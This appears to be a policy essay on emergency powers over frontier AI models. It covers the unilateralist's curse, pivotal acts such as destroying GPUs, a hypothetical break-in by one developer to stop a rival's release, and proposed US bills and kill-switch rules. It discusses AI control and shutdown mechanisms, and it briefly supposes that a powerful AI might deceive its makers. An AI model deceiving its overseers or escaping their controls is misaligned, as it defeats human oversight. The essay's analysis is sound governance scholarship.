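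Rawls defines civil disobedience as a "public, nonviolent, conscientious yet political act contrary to law", usually meant to change a law or policy. Those who practice it appeal to the majority's sense of justice. Someone who conscientiously refuses may have no hope of persuading anybody and simply won't take part.

The distinction affects how long a person has to wait before disobeying. Rawls expected people to try ordinary political appeals before civil disobedience, but he thought a soldier need not carry out an inherently evil command while waiting for an appeal. Anthropic could argue the same if an order required its staff to adapt Claude for killing without human control. It could not have argued this about the June export order, which only told it to stop serving certain customers. Orders to stop doing something rarely make the recipient carry out a grave injustice, and this one did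 not, although shutting down Fable may have been unnecessary.

If Anthropic had openly kept serving foreign customers in June to protest against the letter, this would have been closer to civil disobedience. If it only wanted a judge to decide whether answering a prompt is an export, and would have stopped after losing, Rawls would have called it a test case. A true protest would have fit his conditions for civil disobedience poorly. He wanted people to reserve civil disobedience for clear and substantial injustices, above all violations of equal basic liberties such as the right to vote. He thought economic policy was usually a poor subject for such protest, because judgements about policy depend on speculative theories, statistics and "plain hunch", and because self-interest is hard to keep out. Disputes about how dangerous a model is have the same problems.

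Rawls also thought that the more favoured members of a society have a stronger obligation to obey its laws, since they find it easier to win office and use the political system. He had individual citizens in mind, but the point seems to apply even more strongly to a company whose chief executive can telephone a cabinet secretary. Such a company can hardly claim that the majority has ignored its appeals as it might ignore those of a persecuted minority.

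People who break the law on principle usually show their sincerity by accepting the legal consequences. Philosophers disagree about how much this requires, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience*. Some think a protester may plead not guilty and defend the act in court, and others think a protester may complain about the sentence. A company can't go to prison, and its shareholders pay its fines, so its willingness to be punished is weaker evidence of sincerity. The evidence would be stronger if the executives who made the decision accepted personal liability.

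Merrow's break-in fits neither category, because its main purpose is to stop Larkfield, not to persuade anyone, and no authority ordered Merrow to do anything. The encyclopedia's term for principled lawbreaking that is covert, violent or evasive is uncivil disobedience, and its examples include sabotage. Some philosophers defend particular cases. John Morreall, for instance, defended assaulting a slave owner who was chasing a fugitive. But the slave owner was already doing a terrible wrong to a particular person, while Merrow is relying on a prediction about what strangers will do with Larkfield's weights.

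The legal defence of necessity fits the break-in better. It excuses someone who breaks the law to prevent a greater harm, such as a hiker who breaks into a cabin to survive a blizzard. American courts commonly ask whether the defendant chose the lesser evil, whether the harm was imminent, whether the act could reasonably be expected to prevent it, and whether a legal alternative existed. With twenty minutes left and a judge unable to help, Merrow might satisfy all four, provided Larkfield had no second copy ready to publish.

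Merrow would still face several obstacles to a necessity defence. In *United States v. Oakland Cannabis Buyers' Cooperative* (2001), the Supreme Court called it an open question whether federal courts can recognise the defence when no statute provides it. The main federal law against hacking has no exception for a company with a good motive. The Model Penal Code, which many states have partly copied, denies the defence where the legislature has plainly chosen to exclude it. It also limits the defence for people who recklessly or negligently helped to create the emergency, which could matter if Merrow had been racing Larkfield to build the same model.

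A successful defence might still leave the defendant owing compensation. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910), a crew kept their ship tied to a dock during a violent storm. Minnesota's highest court accepted that this was prudent but made the shipowner pay for the damage to the dock. Merrow could likewise be right to act and still owe Larkfield for the server.

### The unilateralist's curse

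There is also a statistical reason to distrust Merrow's decision, even if its motives are good. Suppose five developers had the evidence and the means to disconnect the server, and four decided against it. Merrow acted because it had the highest estimate of the benefits, and the highest of several estimates tends to be too high. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) compares this to an auction, where the winner is often the bidder who has most overestimated the item's value. The unilateralist's curse is the resulting tendency for a harmful act to happen too often when any one of several well-meaning actors can do it alone.

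In their model, an act has a true value, V, positive if the act would do good overall and negative if it would do harm. Nobody knows V. Each of N actors estimates it with a random error and acts if the estimate is above zero. If F(x) is the chance that an error is smaller than x, one actor wrongly carries out a harmful act with probability p = 1 − F(−V). The chance that at least one actor does so is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

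Suppose that V is −1 and that the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Each actor takes the harmful action only if its error exceeds +1, which happens about 16 percent of the time. The chance that all five avoid the mistake is 0.84⁵, or about 42 percent, so the chance that at least one makes it is about 58 percent.

To bring the group's risk back down to 16 percent, each actor's own risk has to fall to about 3.4 percent. Errors exceed 1.8 about that often, so with a true value of −1, each actor would have to wait for an estimate of about 0.8 before acting. This higher threshold would rarely block a good act, because if V is +1, at least one of the five will still act more than 98 percent of the time. But all five have to raise their thresholds. If Merrow alone does so, the group's risk falls only from 58 to 52 percent.

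Bostrom and colleagues calculate a threshold for a different goal, the best average result across good and bad acts. Under their assumptions, the threshold is 0.54 for two actors and 1 for four. For either goal, the right level of caution depends on how many others could have acted, including those who chose not to.

The curse also works in reverse. If everyone has to take part for something to happen, any one actor can veto it, and the most pessimistic estimate decides. The same arithmetic gives these results for five actors:

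| Who decides | Harmful act (V = −1) goes ahead | Good act (V = +1) fails to happen |
|---|---|---|
| One actor decides for all | 16% | 16% |
| Any one can act, on an estimate above 0 | 58% | 0.01% |
| Any one can act, on an estimate above about 0.8 | 16% | about 1% |
| A majority vote | 3% | 3% |
| Any one can veto | 0.01% | 58% |

If each developer will pause only when all the others do, a single company that underestimates the danger can veto a joint slowdown. A developer that withholds its own model has no such veto, because its rivals can still release theirs. The unilateralist's curse therefore gives no reason to distrust a decision like the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, but it does give reason to distrust a release by whichever developer is least worried about a dangerous kind of model and releases one first.

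These figures hold only if the actors' errors are independent, which is doubtful for companies that read the same research and run similar tests. If all five made exactly the same error, they would behave like one actor and the risk would be 16 percent again. If half of the variance in their errors came from a shared source, the risk would be about 41 percent. So shared errors weaken the curse, but they can also make the remedies fail. Suppose a flawed test leads everyone to overestimate the act's value by one standard deviation. Each actor then has a 50 percent chance of favouring the harmful act, and a majority vote has the same chance of approving it. An earlier draft of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) treats such optimism as a separate problem, because it could mislead even a lone actor.

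### Ways to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which each actor reduces its likelihood of acting alone by just enough to cancel the curse. The most obvious way to follow it is to share evidence. In the example with independent errors, averaging all five estimates would cut the risk of a harmful act to about 1 percent. But actors may not know who the others are, they may still disagree after seeing all the evidence, and the evidence may be too dangerous to share. AI companies also have to worry about antitrust law.

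An actor who can't talk to the others can reason like a careful bidder. Merrow's directors would suppose that their assessment was the most alarming of the five, and act only if they still thought the break-in was worth it. They would have to guess how many other companies could have acted, and few people can do the full calculation.

The remaining approach is to keep one's own opinion but let someone else decide, which Bostrom and colleagues call "comply in action, defy in thought". Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, would reduce the group's risk to that of one person. They suggest better rules: obeying existing laws and institutions that prevent solo action, holding a majority vote, or imagining how such a vote would go. In 1974, American biologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, and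 the pause held until a conference at Asilomar produced guidelines in February 1975.

This gives Merrow a reason to obey the law whether or not the law is wise. If every developer leaves such decisions to the authorities, the most alarmed one no longer decides for everyone. The rule works less well across borders, because the most permissive country can still let its developers go ahead.

It is also unclear who should have a vote. Polling only the companies able to break into Larkfield would skew the result, since others may never have developed the ability because they thought such break-ins were a bad idea. Bostrom and colleagues consider including everyone the act would affect but leave the question open.

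Past experience does not clearly support the principle of conformity, as its proponents admit and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasizes. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought that leaking was wrong. The principle's proponents reply that people may remember the successful mavericks and forget the others, such as the landowner who released rabbits in Australia in 1859. They also suggest that earlier societies may have been so deferential that the curse was useful in counteracting that deference.

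The 2013 draft adds that conformity could help groups that are already powerful. Society is better off if mafia bosses find it hard to cooperate, and the same might be true of AI companies that agree to hide an incident. An employee who reported the incident would be acting alone but would give other people the information to judge for themselves, whereas Merrow's break-in takes a decision away from them. Ellsberg's example therefore supports whistleblowers much more than saboteurs, unless the whistleblowers reveal something that is itself dangerous, like the recipe for a virus.

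### Would a pivotal act save the world or endanger it?

Merrow's break-in would stop one release. For years, some people worried about AI have discussed a far larger step called a pivotal act, a single drastic action that would remove the danger of others building catastrophic AI. They usually imagine a developer doing it with the help of advanced AI. The standard example is "burn all GPUs", which means destroying the specialised chips that companies use to train their models.

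Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn that AI could kill everyone, has made the best-known case for such acts. He argues that a developer that builds a safe and very powerful AI has not solved the problem, because another company may build an unsafe one months later. Persuading people won't stop every competitor in time. He thinks anything strong enough to stop them all is dangerous, so there are no "pivotal weak acts". He used the destruction of chips to illustrate how much power the task would take.

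The AI researcher Andrew Critch (2022), in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, accepts that advanced AI could cause extinction and that an unsafe project would probably follow a safe one if the world allowed it. He denies that the first developer must therefore attack the rest. Long before it could attack, it would have surprising abilities to show influential outsiders, who could then help regulate the technology. He thinks the argument for a pivotal act wrongly assumes that the developer has to do everything itself.

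Critch also argues, more originally, that merely planning such an act does harm. Other companies would learn of the plan from departing staff and fear for their property, or even their safety. That would give them a reason to race, so that they could strike or defend themselves first. The developer would also have to hire people willing to sabotage outsiders, and its managers would have to worry that one of those people might some day turn a copy of the AI against the company. If the team did get a powerful system, they would feel pressure to use it before anyone could stop them. The system might also be deceiving its makers about what it would do.

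The unilateralist's curse makes this worse. If five developers each have such a plan, the world depends on the judgement of whichever one first decides that it is time to act.

Critch thinks that humanity should develop ways to disable hardware in an emergency, but that AI developers should not be the ones planning to use them. Critch (2022), in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, recommends spreading the work across many companies and states, each contributing a part in its own territory. His example is an "AI immune system", in which the internet becomes much more secure and a network of devices can shut down computers that seem to be running rogue AI. This would take longer to arrange than a single act, but no company would have to change the whole world at once, and fewer people would have reason to feel threatened.

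Yudkowsky replied in a comment on that essay that the plan sounded gentle only because it was vague. He asked who would operate the devices, how they would monitor every computer, and what would happen to countries that refused to take part. A network that could switch off machines anywhere would need considerable force behind it, no matter how many institutions built it. This is a fair criticism of the example, though a divided system would at least make it harder for one company to misuse all of it.

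Other readers thought that Critch had misidentified the disagreement. They argued that most people who believe governments can be persuaded don't want pivotal acts either, while those who favour one expect persuasion to fail, so telling them that the job belongs to the United Nations doesn't help. One reader wrote that "Humanity should do X" is "not a plan." Another suggested that many supporters of pivotal acts expect those to fail too, but think regulation is even less likely to succeed.

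Some readers also questioned the premise, shared by Critch and Yudkowsky, that the first developer of a safe and powerful AI would need to stop every other project. The AI might protect people in less aggressive ways, for instance by producing vaccines quickly, strengthening computer security or deterring attackers, and these would be enough if defence can keep up with attack.

Events since 2022 partly support Critch. When Anthropic showed what Mythos Preview could do, senior officials took notice within weeks, so demonstrations can influence governments. But Critch expected outsiders to build regulation, and the US government has so far produced only voluntary schemes and a disputed export order. The pessimists' fear could therefore still prove justified, but that doesn't answer Critch's objection that a secret plan would make the race more dangerous in the meantime.

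### Private violence and a law that may not act

Yudkowsky returned to the use of force in April 2026, after someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky (2026) still believes that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, but he condemns the attack and argues that only law can prevent that outcome. He admits that law also rests on force, but argues that a working state uses force predictably and from a few known sources, so people can avoid it by learning the rules. People could not avoid it this way if anyone who felt desperate were allowed to attack.

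He wants an international treaty that would gather the specialised chips into a limited number of supervised data centres. Countries would enforce it through diplomacy first and, as a last resort, with a conventional military strike on an illegal data centre. He compares this to the agreements that slowed the spread of nuclear weapons without a world dictatorship.

Yudkowsky's main argument against private violence is that it would not work. If the head of Google DeepMind tried to shut the laboratory down, the company would appoint someone else. If one developer collapsed, others would buy the chips it had planned to use. Stopping 5 percent of AI research would slightly delay everyone's death rather than save 5 percent of the people at risk. Violence also loses a movement public sympathy, and he cites evidence that nonviolent movements succeed more often, especially in states with functioning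 police.

Readers disputed that evidence. One pointed to the American Revolution, and another replied that such cases are weak evidence about modern states with effective police. A reader who had reviewed research on protests was about 80 percent confident that violent ones don't work and 90 percent confident that peaceful ones do. A critic objected that the studies measure how people feel about groups described as violent and may miss the effects of intimidation. Even if violence sometimes wins concessions from a government, an attack on one executive would leave the chips, the researchers and the other companies in place.

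The futility argument applies to a petrol bomb or a raid on one competitor, but not to a pivotal act, which is by definition strong enough to stop everyone. It doesn't apply to Larkfield's server either, because disconnecting that one machine before noon would prevent the publication. In those cases the objection has to rest on Yudkowsky's point about predictability. If Merrow may raid a rival whenever it is frightened enough, every developer has to prepare for raids by all the others, which is the fear Critch describes.

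Another objection is that legal authorities may refuse to act. One reader commented on the essay that states are not always the predictable party. Parliament took up arms against Charles I because he was breaking the rules he was supposed to uphold, and modern governments also make exceptions for themselves. The order against Fable is a small example, since Anthropic could not have learned in advance what would trigger it. The reader also thought that people with no lawful protection will defend themselves, and that others should not expect them to hold back.

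This is a serious objection to relying on governments, but a weak defence of private attacks. Congress's failure to pass a treaty or a statute does not make a petrol bomb more effective. A legislature that has heard the evidence and declined to act may be making a terrible mistake, but a company that overrides it also overrides the voters who elected it, and may be acting on the most extreme of several estimates.

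The objection is strongest in an emergency like Larkfield's, where no official can be reached or the law has no remedy, and one limited act would clearly work. If Merrow pulls the cable in such an emergency, it may deserve an acquittal. But it would only be asking a court to excuse a single crime, as a hiker in a blizzard might, and would gain no authority to decide which of its rivals' models the world may have.

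## What limits could bound action taken before the law arrives?

Limits are more useful when people agree on them before a crisis. If a court acquits Merrow for pulling the cable, the verdict settles that case but gives the next frightened company or official little guidance. Some limits are procedural, covering how someone reaches a decision and answers for it, while others restrict what the decision may do. Outsiders can check procedure even when they can't judge the danger. In June 2026 few people could tell how serious the Fable bypass was, but anyone who read Lutnick's letter could see that it gave no reasons.

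### Who decides, on what evidence and with what recourse?

In *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance*, an article for the Washington think tank the American Enterprise Institute, Bailey (2026) complained that officials had still not explained what triggered the order or why they lifted it. He wanted the government to settle in advance who decides, on what evidence, with what notice and with what recourse.

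Written reasons and an expiry date would also be useful limits. If Lutnick had attached his evidence to the order, Anthropic could have answered it point by point while the order was in force. Even a few hours' notice lets a company correct a plain mistake, such as the Pentagon's belief that Anthropic could alter Claude after installation. Without written reasons, a judge can review very little. An expiry date would make the official defend the order again to renew it.

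Bailey's main proposal is a response ladder, in which each level of danger leads to an action that the government has chosen beforehand. The levels would come from a draft scoring method that Anthropic proposed with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It resembles the way security specialists rate software flaws, which usually combines how easily an attacker can use a flaw with how much damage would follow. Bailey does not fill in the rungs, but a simple version might look like this:

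- For a minor bypass, the developer records it and repairs it in the next update.
- For a moderate one, the developer tells CAISI within a day and blocks the affected function until the repair is ready.
- For a serious one, only vetted users keep access.
- For a critical one, the developer suspends the model for up to seven days while outside testers examine it.

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique belonged near the bottom of the scale. An official who thought it belonged at the top would have had to explain why, and the two sides could then have argued about the score rather than each other's motives.

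Scoring a model is harder than scoring a software flaw, though. Other people can reproduce a flaw in a known program, but a model's danger depends partly on abilities that nobody has tried to bring out and partly on what attackers can already do without it. Bailey points out that weaker models on public sale since October 2025 had the same vulnerability as Fable. A useful score would therefore have to measure how much danger a model adds. The four companies' draft is a reasonable start, but a public body should decide the final version, because all four have a commercial interest in how strict the scale is, and Amazon was also the source of the complaint against Fable.

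A few days before the letter arrived, Amodei argued in an essay quoted by Rozenshtein that the government should be able to "block or deter deployment" of a frontier model if a third-party assessment found unacceptable risks. He also asked for "protective measures against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Such measures could include applying the same threshold to all equally capable models and excluding officials who are already in a dispute with the company from the decision. The second rule would have disqualified Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's risk assessment of Anthropic while he was negotiating its contract.

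A company can also ask for so much protection that the power to block unsafe models becomes useless. In October *Politico* published a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the leading bill in the House and thought it might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is now. In a November essay, Amodei again supported a power to block unsafe models. The episode is a good reason to read the procedural clauses of any AI bill as closely as the main power it grants.

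The administration has considered taking the decision away from cabinet secretaries altogether. In July, Bloomberg reported that it might create an independent watchdog modelled on FINRA, the private body that regulates American stockbrokers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Such a watchdog would be less likely to pursue an official's quarrel with a company, but it would be closer to the industry. Its largest members would gain the most from strict rules for newcomers and lenient ones for themselves.

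### Powers that lapse unless legislators renew them

The most detailed scheme for making emergency powers expire comes from Bruce Ackerman, the law professor who wanted to write short-lived powers into law beforehand. Ackerman (2004) designed an "emergency constitution" for the period after a terrorist attack, when a government may detain many people on thin evidence. It would work as follows:

- The executive may act alone for one week if the legislature is sitting, or two weeks at most if it isn't.
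- The emergency then ends unless a majority of legislators vote to continue it, for two or three months.
- Another two months require 60 percent, and the two months after that require 70 percent.
- Every later extension requires 80 percent.

Ackerman calls this a "supermajoritarian escalator". A government can win a bare majority repeatedly, especially if it accuses its opponents of helping terrorists, but it will rarely keep four-fifths of a divided legislature for long. Because the president knows this from the first day, he or she has a reason to use the power gently. Legislators who support the emergency at first can later vote to end it without seeming careless about security. Once it ends, the required majority falls in stages on the same timetable, so a government can't immediately return to the lowest threshold by letting an emergency lapse and declaring a new one.

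Ackerman would give opposition parties most of the seats on the oversight committees, because legislators' votes mean little if the executive controls the information they receive. The committees would have immediate access to every document. The opposition would propose three candidates for each chair, and the majority would choose the one it found least objectionable. The committees would report to other legislators before each vote, in secret if necessary. After the emergency, an inquest led by the opposition would publish its findings within a year. In the United States, "opposition" would mean the party that does not hold the presidency. From January 2027 Democrats will control Congress under a Republican president, so the opposition will have a majority on ordinary committees without any reform.

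Nobody has proposed using this timetable for orders about AI models, but it can be applied to two cases. If Congress was in session, Lutnick's order of 12 June would have lapsed on 19 June unless Congress voted to keep it. He withdrew it 11 days after that date, so the later steps would never have applied. Hegseth's exclusion of Anthropic, which dates from 3 March, would have needed an 80 percent majority to continue by mid-October at the latest, so 21 senators could have ended it. The first deadline therefore provides nearly all the protection against brief orders, while the rising majorities constrain measures that officials would otherwise leave in place for years.

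The scheme fits AI imperfectly. Ackerman assumed attacks would be rare and the need for special powers would fade after each one. He also thought terrorism did not threaten the existence of a stable democracy, so the greater danger was a government that stayed too strong for too long. Someone who believes AI could kill everyone will not accept that premise for AI. A dangerous model also doesn't become safe after 60 days, although defenders may have repaired the software it could attack. If the danger lasts, Congress should pass an ordinary law about it. The escalator would at least force Congress to make that choice. But it would be weaker in a statute than in a constitution, because a later Congress could repeal the statute by an ordinary majority.

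The US National Emergencies Act of 1976 shows the risk of an expiry rule that makes emergencies easier to extend than to end. An emergency under the Act ends after a year unless the president renews it, which takes only a notice. Congress could originally end an emergency by a vote of both houses, which the president could not veto, but the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that such legislative vetoes were unconstitutional. Congress now has to pass a resolution that the president can veto.

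President Trump declared an emergency over the southern border on 15 February 2019. Both houses of Congress voted to end it, but Trump vetoed their resolution, and the House fell short of the two-thirds majority needed to override him (Weitzman 2021). A president with the support of just over a third of one chamber can therefore continue an emergency for years. The emergency that President Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in November 1979 was still in force 45 years later.

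Both the Act and Ackerman's scheme contain an expiry date, but if Congress does nothing, the emergency continues under the Act and ends under Ackerman's scheme. Anyone drafting a power to suspend AI models should decide whether it continues or ends by default before arguing over whether the period is 30 days or 90.

### What three bills in Congress would allow

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would give officials a written power to block a model. Representative Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July with Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and revised it in November without his formal support. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. Maloy is the only Republican now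 behind any of the three bills. Each bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws. In the table, "not described" marks points that the comparison does not address.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may block a model | The Commerce Secretary (July version) | The regulator, by withholding approval | The Commerce Secretary |
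| On what finding | "Imminent catastrophic risk" (July version) | Every covered release needs approval; the test is not described | Unacceptable danger, or "serious and immediate danger" for an emergency order |
| Who tests the model | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the company |
| Review of the decision | Not described | Not described | Sponsors promise "due process"; the procedure is not described |
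| When the power starts | Not described | Not described | Emergency orders almost immediately; most other measures after 18 months |

WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) gives the wording of the July FRONTIER test and adds that a company could face civil or criminal penalties for disobeying. The emergency test in the SAFE AI Act comes from Rep. Sara Jacobs's statement in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

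The MONITOR Act differs most from present law because a developer would have to wait for approval, so a model would stay unreleased if officials did nothing. Under the FRONTIER Act's emergency power, by contrast, a model would stay on sale until the Secretary acted. A fourth bill, the American AI Security Act, falls between the two. It would give the National Security Agency 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension, and the developer would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations. But if the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

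An understaffed regulator could hold up a harmless model for months under a licensing rule, or let a dangerous one through under a deadline rule. Which rule is better depends on whether anyone can undo the release. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can withdraw it later, so release after a missed deadline seems tolerable. If the developer plans to publish the weights, release should wait until someone has examined the model.

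The emergency tests also share a weakness, because "imminent" and "immediate" suggest a disaster that is about to happen. In the Larkfield case, the publication is minutes away, but criminals might need months to turn the weights into an attack on a power grid. A judge who read the words strictly could find no imminent catastrophe at 11.40, even though nobody could prevent one after noon. Congress could avoid this by making the test whether the last good chance to prevent the harm is about to pass.

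All three bills give Commerce both the evaluation system and the power to block. Ackerman describes a Roman rule that separated granting emergency power from holding it. In a crisis, the Senate could ask the consuls, the republic's two chief executives, to appoint a dictator for up to six months, but the consul who made the appointment could not choose himself. Consuls therefore had little to gain from declaring a crisis. Rome appointed about ninety dictators over three centuries, and none exceeded the term. The FRONTIER and MONITOR bills preserve some of this separation, because independent organisations would do the testing. The SAFE AI Act relies on government evaluators, who are probably less easily swayed by a developer's money but may find it hard to contradict their own Secretary. It would help to require a written finding from the evaluators before the Secretary may act, and to publish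 it afterwards.

The bills also differ on models that a company uses only internally, the gap that the Hugging Face break-in exposed. The SAFE AI Act would have evaluators test a model before internal use as well as before release. The purpose clause of the July text, U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act*, covers both development and deployment, and WLRN reports that the Secretary could suspend all or part of a developer's work. The AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown, covers only systems that a company offers to others. It also excludes incidents during structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026). Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the break-in, which began inside a test and involved an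 unreleased model.

Another odd threshold in the Kill Switch bill is that the operator must have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. If "system" means a particular model, Fable would not have qualified, because it was three days old when the government wanted it offline. People understand the dangers of new models least, so a threshold based on the company's total revenue would work better.

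### What should an emergency measure be allowed to do?

An official can follow a perfect procedure and still issue a bad order, so limits on substance matter too. A harm threshold is the obvious first one. OpenAI's definition of "severe harm" could serve as a model, though a government might choose a lower figure for a measure that lasts a few days. Only harm that the measure would prevent should count toward the threshold.

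Officials need evidence about other models before they can say whether suspending one makes sense. Suppose that suspending a model for a week costs its users and developer $350 million, and officials fear an attack that would cause $100 billion in damage. If the suspension would remove the danger completely, it is worth the cost as long as the chance of an attack that week is above 0.35 percent. If attackers could switch to another model nine times out of ten, the suspension would prevent only a tenth of the expected damage, and the chance would have to exceed 3.5 percent. Anthropic's later tests of eight other models were the kind of evidence officials needed in June.

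An official should then use the mildest measure that would work. One of the procurement laws that Hegseth used already contains a similar duty, which he tried to meet with an unsupported assertion. For the duty to have any effect, officials must have to compare the alternatives in writing. Commerce, for example, could have listed a short pause, a block on security-related coding requests and an order limited to the model's weights, and explained in a sentence why each would fail. The response ladder would make this easier, because officials would have chosen the milder steps before a crisis.

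An order's scope should also match the danger. The order can name the model, the ability that worries officials and the users barred from access. Lutnick's order named two models, but it defined the barred users so broadly that Anthropic had to cut off everyone. Before signing an order, an official should ask what the company will have to do to comply.

Reversible measures are preferable because officials will sometimes be wrong. Suspending access to a model is easier to undo than deleting it, but restoring access doesn't undo all the harm. A hospital can't get back the 18 days it went without Fable, and neither can a small company whose customers left. Ackerman insists that the government fully compensate people it detains in an emergency who turn out to be innocent. Detention is a far worse injury than losing software, and paying Anthropic for every lost sale might deter officials from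 acting even when they should. A more modest version would compensate customers if the government's evidence turned out to be poor. It would also give the Treasury a reason to ask questions before the next order.

Private developers need a stricter limit. No rule should authorise them to use force or break into a rival's computers. One reason is the unilateralist's curse, since a general permission would leave the decision to whichever company was most alarmed. A court may still excuse someone like Merrow in an extreme case. Companies will be more careful about acting if they have to hope for an acquittal than if they have permission in advance.

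Nobody should come out of an emergency with more lasting power than they had before it. Roman dictators gave up office after six months. In ending the June dispute, however, Commerce obtained promises from Anthropic about later models and reserved the right to reimpose the controls. Some of those promises were probably good policy, but officials should seek them through legislation or a separate agreement that the company is free to refuse, not as a condition of lifting an order.

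Developers can gain from restraint too. If a company declares a model too dangerous to sell but uses it to build a better one, it gets a benefit that its customers and rivals don't. The company should therefore also restrict its own use, at least of the abilities that led it to withhold the model. OpenAI partly did this with Astra in August.

### Keeping later choices open

The last limit on substance is that an emergency measure should leave the legislature free to choose differently later. Christoph Winter, who directs the research group LawAI, and his colleague Charlie Bullock develop this idea more broadly in *Radical Optionality* (2026). They argue that AI may transform society within ten years, but that what it will be able to do is deeply uncertain. Some government oversight seems inevitable to them, and governments need years to build the staff and secure systems to do it well. They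 conclude that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now and spend almost without limit on preparing to regulate.

Their preparations would supply much of the evidence that officials lacked in June. Developers would report sensitive test results to a federal agency and publish the rest. Independent auditors would check whether companies follow their own safety plans, and employees could report a serious danger to the government even if nobody had broken a law. The burden can be small. Under a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed, about five companies would each have sent roughly one email every few months. The government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI.

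Winter and Bullock also want rules that can change with the technology. One method is an if-then rule, which takes effect only when a specified event occurs, such as a model passing a test for a dangerous ability. Another is to let an agency define which models a law covers. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model from a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. An agency could have updated the threshold much faster than the legislature. Winter and Bullock concede that such discretion can raise constitutional problems and leaves important choices to unelected officials, so they would limit its scope and keep Congress and the White House in control of the agency.

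Their essay concerns regulation in general, but it suggests a test for a single act, which is whether Congress would have as many real choices afterwards as before. A two-week suspension passes this test, but publishing a model's weights or destroying the only copy of a model fails it. Stopping Larkfield's publication at 11.40 passes easily, since Congress could still allow the publication a month later.

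The approach depends on having time to prepare. In April, Winter and Bullock hoped that no government would have to make a dramatic decision about AI at short notice, but seven weeks later Commerce had to make one. Bailey doubts that the federal government has enough expertise to judge frontier risks quickly enough. This supports Winter and Bullock's case for building capacity, but it also means that an emergency power has to work before that capacity exists. They also defended their policies as more realistic than stricter ones. That argument is somewhat weaker now that Schiff has proposed a licensing system and the SAFE AI Act would let CAISI cap how quickly a company's models improve, though neither bill has passed.

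### Would these limits slow the response to a fast-moving danger?

An official can gather evidence, compare alternatives and notify a company without responding too late to a rapid attack, because most of these steps can follow the order. Before signing, the official needs to identify the model, the danger and the mildest adequate measure. The full evidence can reach the company the next day, an independent tester can report within the week, and a judge can review the order while it is in force. Ackerman likewise lets the executive act first and makes the legislature's approval a condition of continuing. On 12 June officials spent hours talking to Anthropic before they sent the letter, so writing a paragraph of reasons would not have delayed them much.

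For some dangers, a government order would be too slow, whatever limits applied to it. In August, OpenAI gave its staff 30 minutes to check a top-priority alert. No cabinet secretary can read a file, consult colleagues and issue an order in that time, so the developer has to stop the system. The most useful part of the Kill Switch bill may therefore be its requirement that companies keep a working way to shut down their systems. Federal rules on this would be due 90 days after the bill becomes law.

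Secrecy is a harder problem, because attackers could have copied the bypass if Commerce had published everything it knew about it. Ackerman proposes that an opposition-led committee see everything and decide how much the public may know, since it would have no wish to hide the government's embarrassments and would not want to be blamed for helping an attacker. Much of the secret material also loses its value quickly. Once Anthropic's new classifier blocked the technique, officials had much less reason to keep silent about why they had acted.

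Even so, a threshold will occasionally stop an official who was right about the danger. A judge might find the Larkfield official's evidence just short of the statutory test, for example. Limits can't eliminate such cases, and anyone who then acts without authority must, as Gross described, admit the breach and accept judgement. A good emergency statute would make those cases rarer, since the official in the original story had no law to apply.

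### Would the emergency power become permanent?

The opposite worry is that officials will constantly use a carefully designed emergency power. Ackerman raises it against his own scheme: "If you build it, they will come". Officials who now handle a moderate crisis with ordinary law may start calling it an emergency because the power is available. Regular votes alone evidently don't prevent an emergency from becoming normal. A footnote in his article gives the example of Israel, which has been under an official state of emergency since its creation and whose parliament can extend it each year by a simple majority, as often as it likes.

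Tribe and Gudridge (2004) answered Ackerman in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*. They distrusted any talk of setting the Constitution aside in times of peril, even when the aim was to protect it from distortion. Their suspicion is healthy, but leaving emergency powers unwritten hasn't stopped American officials from finding some. Lutnick used an export law and had no legislative deadline to meet. If officials will act anyway, a narrow power that expires seems safer than a broad one they improvise.

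AI could strain such an emergency power more than terrorism does, because officials may have reason to use it often. OpenAI alone finished at least three major models between June and September. If each new model could count as an emergency, officials would in effect be running a licensing system, with fewer safeguards than the MONITOR Act might provide. Each order should therefore apply only to a particular model and ability, not to frontier AI in general. Congress could also require Commerce to propose ordinary rules once it has used the emergency power a set number of times, such as twice in one year.

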